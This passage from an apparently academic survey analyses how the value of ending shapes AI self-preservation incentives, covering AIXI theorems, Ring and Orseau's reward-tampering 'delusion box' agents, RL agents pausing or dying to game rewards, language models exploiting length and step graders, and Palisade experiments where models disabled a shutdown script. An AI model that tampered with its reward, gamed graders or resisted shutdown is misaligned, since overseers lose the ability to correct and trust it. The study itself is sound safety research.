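If the gamble is available at every step, the threshold is still 2/7, and the agent gambles every time if the risk is lower than that. At a risk of 20% per step, always gambling is worth about 14.3, compared with 10 for staying safe, but the agent has only an 11% chance of still receiving percepts after ten steps. It still satisfies Theorem 7, because it never takes an action that is certain to kill it.

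A reward shift changes how much risk the agent accepts. With c added to every reward, the safe stream is worth 10 + 10c and the gamble is worth (1 − p)(14 + 10c), so the agent accepts the gamble when

p < 4/(14 + 10c).

With c = 10 the limit falls from 29% to 3.5%, and with c = 100 it falls to 0.4%. With c = −1, the safe reward becomes 0, and the agent accepts any risk short of certainty. Martin and colleagues write that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive for self-preservation. The gamble shows these differences in strength, but a designer who tested the agent only on actions that cause certain death would see no difference between c = 0 and c = 100.

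Farsightedness has a similar effect. When γ = 0.99, the safe stream is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 104(1 − p), so the limit is below 4%. The gamble offers the same gain as before, but the agent has far more future reward to lose.

When rewards are negative, the agent will accept an extra penalty for a chance to stop. If it would otherwise receive −1 on every step forever, it will accept one of up to 1.11 on a single step in return for a 10% chance that the stream ends at the start of that step.

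### Agents that can write their own rewards

In these examples the agent had to work for its rewards and weigh them against the risk of ending. Ring and Orseau (2011) argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can get the highest possible reward without working for it will do nothing except try to survive.

Their agents resemble AIXI, but each has access to a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's inputs. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a short program, which the box applies to the observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any means by which a real machine could tamper with its own sensors or with the hardware that delivers its reward.

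A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. A learning agent must first become confident that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it can earn 0.5 per step without using the box, this threshold is two-thirds.

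Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 on each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Their Statement 6 is that, in a simple special case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

In this special case, the agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent sets its reward to 1 while the original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the environment has installed the simpleton. The reward on each step therefore equals the survival agent's utility. Since both agents maximise the same quantity over the same horizon, they make the same choices.

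The gamble explains why this agent is much more cautious than AIμ with ordinary positive rewards. An agent that earns 1 per step will risk death for a chance at 5. If the agent already receives the maximum on every step, no gamble can increase its reward, so it won't risk death for a better one. It may still accept some risk of death to avoid a larger risk.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. They think the result holds more generally for real reward-seeking agents "under reasonable circumstances". How far it extends depends on several features of the special case.

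The agent protects its original code mainly because the simpleton receives a reward of 0. If the environment could instead install a program that also set the reward to 1, the agent would have no reason to protect its code. If the designer lowered the scale so that the box could report at most −1, while the simpleton still received 0, the agent would try to get its code overwritten. Ring and Orseau keep rewards between 0 and 1, so the second case doesn't arise, but their survival agent depends on the reward scale in the same way as AIμ does.

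The agent must also be able to keep observing the world while it falsifies its reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the rest of the observation still contains everything the world sent, including the true reward, so the agent can watch for threats while it gives itself a perfect score. Their goal-seeking agent scores its observations against a fixed goal, so to falsify its score it generally has to replace the observations themselves. This agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box, or use the box at once if the outside world is too dangerous.

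Statement 6 concerns an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it, and another of their arguments shows how a learning agent could go wrong. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once a learning survival agent believes this strongly enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops punishing the action.

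In this model, the environment overwrites the agent's code, but the percept stream continues. An external computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there, so the agent can't lose its hardware. If the environment never restores the original code, the simpleton's endless zeros amount to a death-state with a death-reward of 0. The model therefore supports a claim only about agents that correctly foresee such a state.

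Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains utility as it rules out hypotheses about its environment. The delusion box is of little use to it, because it can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself. It still has a reason to protect its code, since the simpleton can't choose informative actions. But an intact agent gains no utility unless it learns something, so the knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If overwriting its code makes every later observation predictable, it can score only while its code is intact, and even then only when an observation surprises it. Such an agent could accept some danger for what it might learn, just as the gambling agent did for a reward of 5.

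Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general intelligence. They define its utility as minus the total prior weight of the hypotheses that still fit its history, so every score is negative. This causes no problem in their model because the percept stream never stops. If the stream could stop and the end counted as zero, stopping would be the agent's best outcome, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 8. Adding 1 to every score would not change the agent's preferences among endless streams, but would give it a reason to avoid the end.

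## Do trained systems show these incentives?

Some trained agents prolong or shorten their episodes for the reasons the theory gives. The clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, where researchers changed the reward that follows the end of an episode and the agents' behavior changed with it. Several better-known examples have other causes. A game-playing agent may let its character die because the game then restarts, and a language model may write long answers because the program that scores them doesn't distinguish useful steps from filler.

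### Game players that pause or die

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games using a short recording of a person playing each one. It looked for numbers in the console's memory that had tended to rise during the person's game, such as the score. To find button presses that would raise them further, it saved the game, tried about 40 continuations and went back to the saved point. In Tetris, placing a piece earned a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

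The program compared the contents of memory at different moments. It did not add up rewards, and nobody had given the end of the game a value, so this only resembles an agent avoiding an end that is worth less than carrying on. In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thought that pausing probably registered as modest progress, because some counters in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

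The same program did little to avoid losing lives in games that quickly return the player to the screen. In Super Mario Bros. it jumped into a pit that was easy to avoid. Murphy attributed this to two things: going back one screen was only a small setback, and the number of lives was not among the quantities the program tried to increase.

Restarting also explains a case from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player is a bird that earns points by eating seed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get themselves killed on Level 1. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of that level, where it earns more than it can on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. If death had ended the agent's percepts for good, an agent that only ever gained points would have had a reason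 to stay alive.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. For 4.5 hours a person watched the agent play and blocked fatal moves, and a neural network then learned to do the blocking. An early version of the network kept deaths rare at first. But after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, and the network failed to block this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

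They also tried leaving the agent free to act and penalizing the forbidden behavior by more than the agent could earn in an episode. The behavior became rare but never stopped. In Pong, where the agent was forbidden to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, they traced this to forgetting. As the agent kept learning, it forgot how large the penalty was and had to relearn it. A trained agent attempted the forbidden move about 0.012 times per episode. When the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its most probable action, it never attempted the move. An agent that occasionally destroys itself may therefore have no preference for ending.

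### Rewards learned from an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability, D, that each step came from the expert. The reward rises with D, so the agent earns more by behaving in ways the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that the usual reward formulas also bias the agent toward longer or shorter episodes. One, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Since these methods implicitly treat the end of an episode as worth zero, the first gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode and the second a reason to cut it short, regardless of what the expert did.

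In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A second agent goes from state 2 back to state 1 before repeating the expert's route. Under −log(1 − D), with a fully trained discriminator, the step from 1 to 2 has a reward of 0.301 and the step to the goal 0.477. The step back has a reward of 0, because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of

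0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77,

and the route with the detour has a return of

0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.06.

The agent that doubles back earns more than a perfect imitator.

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by letting the discriminator score the absorbing state too. They added an input that marks a state as absorbing, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end there. If it scores the absorbing state at D = 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.301 on every step after the goal.

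| Reward per step after the goal | Direct route | Route with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 0.301 | 30.28 | 29.98 |

The direct route is now better because it reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner. The same remedy works for a reward shift.

To test the positive formula alone, the researchers fixed D at 0.5 for every step in the hopper task, which gave the agent the same positive reward whatever it did. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent that had directly copied the expert's actions. Only the length of the episode could affect its return, so the result is purely a terminal-value effect. This effect helped because a hopper has to stay upright to hop. A hopper that stood still for all 1,000 steps would score about the same in the standard task, which gives a bonus of 1 for each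 step on which the hopper hasn't fallen.

The same formula hurt performance when the task called for speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. With the positive formula and no reward after the end, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. An agent trained with the new method soon learned to imitate the demonstrators. This comparison is harder to interpret than the hopper test, because the new method's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be negative as well as positive.

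That formula has its own bias if the end counts as zero. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues compared training with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state, and concluded that this formula also needs one. The negative reward range arose from the learning process without anyone choosing it, and the agents responded to it much as AIμ would.

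### Time limits that the agent takes for endings

A more common error puts a value of zero where nothing has really ended. Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they correct the estimated value of one state by using the estimated value of the next. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, Pardo and colleagues give the target for the correction as

target = r, if the environment itself ended the episode,

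target = r + γV(s′), in all other cases, including a time limit,

where V(s′) is the current estimate of the value of s′. Consider a walker that could earn 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, its position is worth 100. If a clock stops the trial, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is again 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1.

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of treating a time limit as an ending in a small grid, with a reward of 50 in one corner and a reward of 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and every training episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as an ending always headed for the nearer reward. An agent with the correct learning rule headed for the reward of 50 even when it was more than three steps away. They also trained agents to push a cube to a series of targets in 50-step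 episodes. In test episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent with the correct rule reached far more targets.

*Learning to Locomote* found significant gains from the same correction in simulated walking tasks, especially Ant and HalfCheetah, where the simulated walker often lasts until the time limit. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and earlier researchers had found that a large store could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues found that in one of the tasks that had shown this slowdown, the size of the store made almost no difference once the agent handled time limits correctly.

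Software now makes the distinction explicit. Gym, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, used to report the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". Since version 0.26 it has reported two, "terminated" for an ending that belongs to the task and "truncated" for one imposed from outside, such as a time limit. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the change. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* labels the old line of code incorrect. That line drops the next state's value whenever "done" is true, while the new one drops it only when "terminated" is true.

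These mistakes distort an agent's estimate of its future without giving it a reason to hasten or delay the end. One of Pardo and colleagues' agents, a hopper with no clock in its input and no discounting, behaved more like the loitering robot. It learned to stay in one place and collect the bonus for not falling. The bonus does make standing still worthwhile, but training without a clock was also very unstable when the discount factor was large, so this agent may have failed to learn anything better.

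### Survival under the wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try actions itself. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 such agents with five algorithms. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On the hopper task, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and stayed upright for longer. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards.

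The theory predicts that a hopper trained on reversed rewards should learn to fall if falling is worth zero, since most of its other rewards are now negative. Li and colleagues trained the hopper and a similar two-legged walker on wrong rewards, but they deleted the transitions that marked a fall as the end. The agents therefore had no zero to compare with their rewards, so the experiment doesn't test this prediction.

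Li and colleagues begin their explanation with the pessimism of offline algorithms. Since the agent can't check what would happen in situations missing from its recordings, the algorithm assumes that those situations are bad. A recording of a hopper stops soon after the hopper falls, so the longer recordings mostly show better hopping, and an agent has to stay up to remain in familiar situations. In a small grid example, the algorithm treats any recording shorter than a full episode as if it had the lowest possible return. This works like a very low death-reward, but it comes from how the algorithm treats the unknown rather than from the reward scale.

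HalfCheetah is a useful check because all its recordings are equally long, so length doesn't indicate quality. In most cases, agents trained on wrong rewards there did at best about as well as the recorded behavior. Results were also weaker for hopper and walker recordings that mixed many styles of movement, because agents then had more ways to stay within the data. The algorithm also mattered. One of the five failed almost completely on the walker when the rewards were wrong.

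In 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, the survival tendency worked against the rewards. Recordings of failures ran for the full 500 steps, while recordings of successes ended sooner, with a signal that the goal state would last indefinitely. The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so the longer recordings of failures generally had higher returns, and an agent that only maximized return over the recordings would have put off reaching the goal. The two most pessimistic algorithms still generally succeeded at least as often as agents that copied the recordings. They favored the successes because an agent in a goal state that lasts indefinitely never leaves its data. Li and colleagues caution that the same tendency could lead an agent to the wrong behavior if the recordings had the opposite bias, even with correct rewards.

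### When a language model stops writing

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stops when it selects a special token that marks the end of the text. In reinforcement learning on language models, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each token is an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) follows the textbook convention, in which choosing the end token takes the model to an absorbing state with no further reward. The score for the whole answer arrives on that last step, every earlier token has a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. A correct answer therefore has the same return whether it is 50 tokens long or 5,000, so the reward itself favors neither length.

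Training also needs a maximum answer length. *Hista and Numca* (2026) and *ESPO* (2026) both treat reaching the maximum as the end of the episode, just like the end token. An answer cut off at that point is scored as unfinished, so its score will usually be low. This makes sense if the trained model will face the same limit in use, but if users will allow longer answers, it repeats the mistake of treating a time limit as an ending and discourages reasoning that would have succeeded with a higher limit.

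A model may also have an incentive to give up on a hard problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies this using a reward on the end token, and defines the value of a partial answer as the reward still expected from it. If scores are 0 or 1 and there is no penalty for using tokens, giving up for a value of 0 is never better than continuing, so the model needs an added incentive to stop, such as a penalty for each token.

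Suppose a model can answer a problem in 100 tokens with a 20% chance of being right, or in 2,000 tokens with a 90% chance. A correct answer scores 1. The model can also select the end token immediately and score 0.

| Training scheme | Stop at once | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or penalty per token | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Penalty of 0.0002 per token | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
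| Penalty of 0.001 per token | 0 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| Penalty of 0.003 per token | 0 | −0.10 | −5.10 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A small penalty leaves the long answer best, a larger one favors the short answer, and the largest favors silence. Discounting can also favor a short answer over a long one, but it can't make answering worse than silence, because it shrinks a positive reward without pushing it below zero. A bonus of 0.001 per token would instead make 8,000 tokens of nonsense worth 8, far more than any correct answer of ordinary length.

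*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) reports this effect of a bonus. In one version of the method, almost every token received a reward of zero or more, regardless of its contribution to the answer, and the end token received no distinctive reward. The model's outputs kept growing longer during training. The growth stopped when the researchers combined the rewards into one score for the whole answer and attached it to the end token. This is the closest match in a language model to an agent that avoids a zero-valued end because each further step brings more reward. The test is imperfect because the change also replaced many scores with a single overall judgment, but the original scheme is the one that should cause trouble according to the theory.

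The evidence about penalties is mostly argument. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model might end its answer prematurely to limit the total penalty, and adds that no single penalty would suit problems that need answers of different lengths. It considers discounting less harmful, although heavy discounting makes a distant correct answer count for little. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of policies, this danger disappears when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The best policy then has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies that achieve it, the shortest expected length. In the table's example, the 2,000-token answer beats the 100-token answer when γ is above about 0.9992.

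*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of overly strong discounting on a model with 8 billion parameters, using separate discount factors for different rewards. Lowering the factor for correct answers reduced performance and made the model switch between approaches more often, quickly dropping any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. This behavior resembles giving up, but it happens because discounting makes the final reward count for too little, so changing the value of the end would not fix it.

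### Answers whose length misleads the grader

Many systems score each step of a solution with another neural network, called a process reward model. Models trained this way have produced both very long and very short answers, and the scoring explains most of them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one scheme gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the overall verdict. The number of steps rose steadily during training, even though averaging meant that extra steps brought no automatic bonus. The grader performed poorly on long solutions and found only a few of the wrong steps, so length concealed errors. Another scheme in the same experiments divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and models collapsed to single-step solutions.

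*Stop Summation* (2025) also found that answers collapsed to a single step, but that step contained a huge number of tokens, so the model had not learned to end its text early. The cause was the baseline, a typical score that training algorithms subtract from each answer's score to judge whether it was better than usual. The way it was calculated here penalised answers with more steps more heavily. Other answers in the study contained no real steps at all. The grader scored each piece of text without information about whether anything would follow, and it gave high scores to meaningless text with no solution after it. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in one run, rewards and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365.

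Repetition can have the same origin. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that two kinds of step-scoring model gave rapidly rising rewards while the trained model repeated itself and its accuracy fell. Tying each step's score to the final result prevented this. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes models trained to reason about charts with a direct reward for length. Some of them earned that reward in an unintended way, by adding blank lines or copies of the same step.

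Experiments on shutdown raise a similar question about causes. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. A low value for ending would explain this, but so would the unfinished problems, since a model can't solve them once the computer is off. Instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of the task help distinguish the two explanations. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave such instructions, the models they tested allowed the shutdown, which suggests that the unfinished task mattered more. But Palisade reported that some models interfered even when explicitly told to allow shutdown, so the unfinished task may not account for every case. Rewarding only finished answers gives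 a model a reason to reach the end of its task, but no reward for running longer.

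## What does survival teach an agent about its risk of ending?

AIμ knows the risk of each action, but AIXI has to estimate that risk from a history in which it survived every step. Martin and colleagues take AIXI's semimeasure loss as this estimate. They proved that the loss goes to zero as long as AIXI's percepts keep coming, whatever the true risk is.

An environment is safe if it always produces a next percept, after any history and any action, and risky otherwise. Theorem 9 shows that if the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated risk goes to zero with probability 1, whichever actions it takes. The proof uses a standard result that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Since the true probabilities of the next percept sum to one, the sum of AIXI's probabilities must approach one too.

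### A risky environment and its safe twin

For risky environments, Martin and colleagues compare the true environment μ with a safe twin, obtained by normalisation. Suppose μ gives a green light probability 0.6, a red light 0.3, and the end of the stream 0.1. The twin rescales the probabilities of the lights to 2/3 for green and 1/3 for red. It gives each light 1/0.9 times the probability that μ does, so seeing either one multiplies the odds of μ against its twin by 0.9.

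The same calculation works for any percept and any loss L. After t steps,

odds = prior odds × (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂) … (1 − L_t).

No factor in this product is greater than 1, so no percept can raise the odds of μ (Theorem 10). The odds stay the same after a step without risk and fall after each risk the agent survives. Only a missing percept would favor μ, and the agent can never learn from one.

Suppose Hutter's robot faces a 10% risk at every step, starts with equal belief in μ and its twin, and considers nothing else.

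| Steps survived | Odds of μ against its twin | Probability of μ | Predicted risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

The true risk is 10% in every row.

How quickly the robot gains confidence depends on its prior and the size of the risk. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program, so if the twin needed 10 more bits than μ, AIXI would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of μ. The odds would become even after 66 survived steps if the risk were 10% per step, and after 690 if it were 1%.

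AIXI also considers environments in which the risk of ending begins later. For example, one program might print 1,000 percepts and then stop, while its twin prints the same percepts and continues. Surviving those 1,000 steps doesn't make the first program less likely relative to its twin, because both predict survival up to that point. Survival is evidence against risks the agent has already faced, but it can leave the probability of a later risk unchanged.

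Growing confidence can change what the agent does. In the earlier gamble for a reward of 5, the agent accepted any risk below 2/7. If the gamble actually carries a 40% risk, AIμ, which uses the true risk, refuses. A learner that gives equal weight to a 40% risk and to no risk estimates the risk at 20%, so it gambles. If it survives three times, its estimate falls to about 7%, and it has even less reason to stop. Martin and colleagues observe that the more risk AIXI is exposed to, the further its behavior departs from AIμ's.

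### When almost no history lasts forever

If μ is computable and risky, AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin, and its estimated risk of ending goes to zero (Theorem 11). Martin and colleagues restrict this result to AIXI because their proof uses AIXI's prior. They state that the convergence happens "with μ-probability 1", which is hard to interpret if the risk of ending is 10% at every step.

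Wyeth and Hutter later showed how to make sense of such statements. They proved that a semimeasure determines a unique probability measure over histories of every length, including those that stop. In the robot's case, the histories that stop before the first percept have a probability of 0.1, those that stop after one percept 0.09, those that stop after two 0.081, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so histories that go on forever have probability 0. Because a history that stops has no long-run limit, AIXI's estimate has no limit with probability 1.

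The proof of Theorem 11 has the same problem. It shows that the expected sum of squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's is finite, where each step is weighted by its probability under μ. With a 10% risk of ending at each step, the chance of reaching later steps shrinks so fast that this sum would be finite even if AIXI never learned anything.

But an intermediate step in the proof gives a stronger bound, which uses the twin's probabilities instead. In the twin every history continues, and the expected total is still at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the twin's shortest description. Theorem 11 is therefore best read as conditional on survival. If percepts keep arriving, as they do in the twin, AIXI's estimated risk goes to zero.

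The statement about μ is more informative when the risks shrink. If the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of surviving forever. On the histories where it survives, AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero, and so does the true risk. In general, an agent can have a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks along its path have a finite sum, so they must fall towards zero. There is therefore zero probability that AIXI survives forever and becomes certain of its safety while a substantial risk persists.

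AIXI can still badly underestimate its risk for a while. If robots face a 10% risk at each step, about one in eight survives 20 steps, and each survivor then estimates the risk per step at about 1%.

### The cliff

The convergence in Theorem 11 is on-sequence, meaning that it concerns only the actions AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions, one perfectly safe and the other a jump off a cliff that is certain to kill the agent. AIXI never jumps, so it never runs a risk. Because μ and its twin make identical predictions about everything AIXI experiences, the odds between them never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but it can keep its off-sequence belief that a jump would be fatal. Martin and colleagues remark that AIXI becomes sure it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

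Whether a learning agent jumps off the cliff depends on its prior probability p that the jump is fatal. Suppose that staying put brings a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9, and that jumping, if harmless, brings a reward of 5 every time. An agent that survives one jump can infer that jumping is harmless and keep doing it, for a total of 50. The first jump is therefore worth 50(1 − p), so the agent stays put if p is above 0.8.

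With p = 0.9, the agent stays put forever and p remains at 0.9, so if the cliff is harmless, the agent never finds out. With p = 0.7, it jumps. If it survives, p falls to zero at once, because the fatal hypothesis assigned zero probability to any further percept. If the cliff is fatal, the agent dies before its history contains any evidence that could correct p.

### Is the growing confidence a mistake?

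Suppose that 2,000 robots enter test halls. Half of the robots face a 10% risk of ending at each step, the other half are in safe halls, and no robot knows which kind of hall it is in. After 20 steps, about 122 robots are still running in the risky halls and all 1,000 in the safe ones. Each survivor assigns a probability of 0.11 to being in a risky hall, which matches the actual share of survivors there (122 of 1,122). The survivors in the risky halls reason correctly, but they are too confident because their evidence is misleading.

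An onlooker who saw the wrecks would know that the other 878 robots had been in risky halls. The onlooker's probability of a risky hall, averaged over all 2,000 robots, would still be one half. The robots' own estimates only fall because a robot that is wrecked, which is the event that would raise its estimate, can no longer update.

Martin and colleagues call AIXI's growing confidence counterintuitive and attribute it to an "observation selection effect", a term they take from Nick Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. This effect occurs when the way an observer gets evidence filters out some of what happened. For example, a fishing net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the fisher learns little about smaller fish from the catch.

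Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that a filter of this kind makes people underestimate natural catastrophes. Let P be the probability of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period and Q the probability that humanity survives one. Among the histories that humanity survives, the share with an eruption is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical records as a guide to events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They therefore reject an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived about 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. By the same reasoning, the robot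 should take no reassurance from its record of survival, since the end of its stream is an event with Q = 0.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Given that humanity survived, the observed frequency of eruptions does suggest a higher true rate, but survival suggests a lower one, and the two effects cancel.

A record of 110 periods with 10 eruptions, none of them fatal, makes this concrete. If Q is 0.1, the probability of this exact record is

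P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰.

The last factor, the chance of surviving ten eruptions, is the same for every value of P, so it can't affect the comparison between them. The value of P that best fits the record is 10/110, or 1/11, which makes the record more than a billion billion times as likely as 1/2 does. When every eruption is fatal, the probability of surviving n periods is (1 − P)ⁿ, the expression that lowered the robot's odds.

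The net is a misleading comparison because people naturally assume that the size of its holes doesn't depend on the fish. Thomas points out that if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes would be good evidence that the pond contained no small fish. Survival likewise depends on the risk. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone. An Earthling of her generation could not have made that discovery, but the two know the same facts, so they should arrive at the same estimate of the risk.

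*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a forum post by tobycrisford, uses a thought experiment to test whether survival carries information. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again with either gun. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch. If survival carried no information, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun. A commenter who had defended treating one's own existence as given came to agree that this was incoherent for someone who must also decide what to do next.

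The dispute isn't entirely over. Thomas expects controversy about one of his premises, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. *Against Anthropic Shadow* allows that the original argument could work if there were very many inhabited planets and people reasoned as if they were drawn at random from the observers at the same point in their planets' histories, but it calls that choice of comparison group arbitrary.

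These complications arise for observers who may be unsure which observer they are, and AIXI has no such uncertainty. It has its prior before the first percept arrives, and each of its hypotheses already specifies how likely the stream is to last 20 steps. When the stream does last that long, AIXI updates in the ordinary way, so its confidence is as reasonable as its prior.

By contrast, a designer who looks only at surviving robots learns little from their survival about the risk of ending. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. Because he chose them for their age, this is little or no evidence about the diet. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, it would be good evidence. The designer likewise needs to know how many robots there were at the start.

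### Learners that see many endings

In most practical reinforcement learning, an ending closes only one episode. The learning algorithm keeps the record and starts another episode, so it can learn from endings. If a learner is comparing a risk of 10% per step with a risk of 1%, each survived step multiplies the odds of the higher risk by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, while an ending multiplies them by 10. One ending therefore outweighs about 24 survived steps. If the true risk is 10%, an ending comes about once every ten steps, so the learner soon discovers the danger. A single ending also rules out the hypothesis of no risk, which AIXI's own history can never do.

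*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from being switched off. In its model an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, watches the agent and may stop it. Each action adds a cost, which may be negative if the observer approves, to a running total. The higher the total, the more likely the observer is to stop the agent, which then receives a reward of 0 until the episode ends. The agent never sees the costs and has to infer them from when the observer stops it or lets it continue.

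The agent learns from both stopping and continuing, as in the comparison of 10% with 1%. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in the same situation. With 100 times as many attempts, the bound on the error falls to about a tenth. Learning is harder when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because an extra cost then hardly changes the probability of stopping.

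The researchers tested a practical version of the method in a driving game. The agent earned rewards for overtaking, but it wasn't told that a simulated passenger disliked it when the car picked up coins. An agent that estimated the hidden costs scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for a standard algorithm and 5.9 for the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for each stop. In another test, the researchers trained the simulated passenger on 512 examples of people stopping the car. The agent that estimated hidden costs scored 8.3, the standard algorithm 4.9, and the version with a fixed penalty 7.4. The gap between 8.3 and 7.4 is smaller than the variation between runs.

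The method is designed to be optimistic about danger. It trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions whose risk is uncertain. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the average score fell from 8.2 to 1.3 when the researchers used the average of the estimates instead. Optimism is acceptable here because a mistake ends only one episode and helps the agent do better in the next. An agent with only one life that followed the same rule might jump off the cliff because it was uncertain whether the fall would be fatal.

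An agent can learn from episodes only about endings that its records survive. After thousands of stopped episodes, it may predict very accurately when a passenger will stop the car, but it has never observed the end of its own training. Unless it has other evidence about that risk, such as what happened to similar systems, its only evidence is that it has survived so far.

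## Is the missing probability a chance of death or a lack of knowledge?

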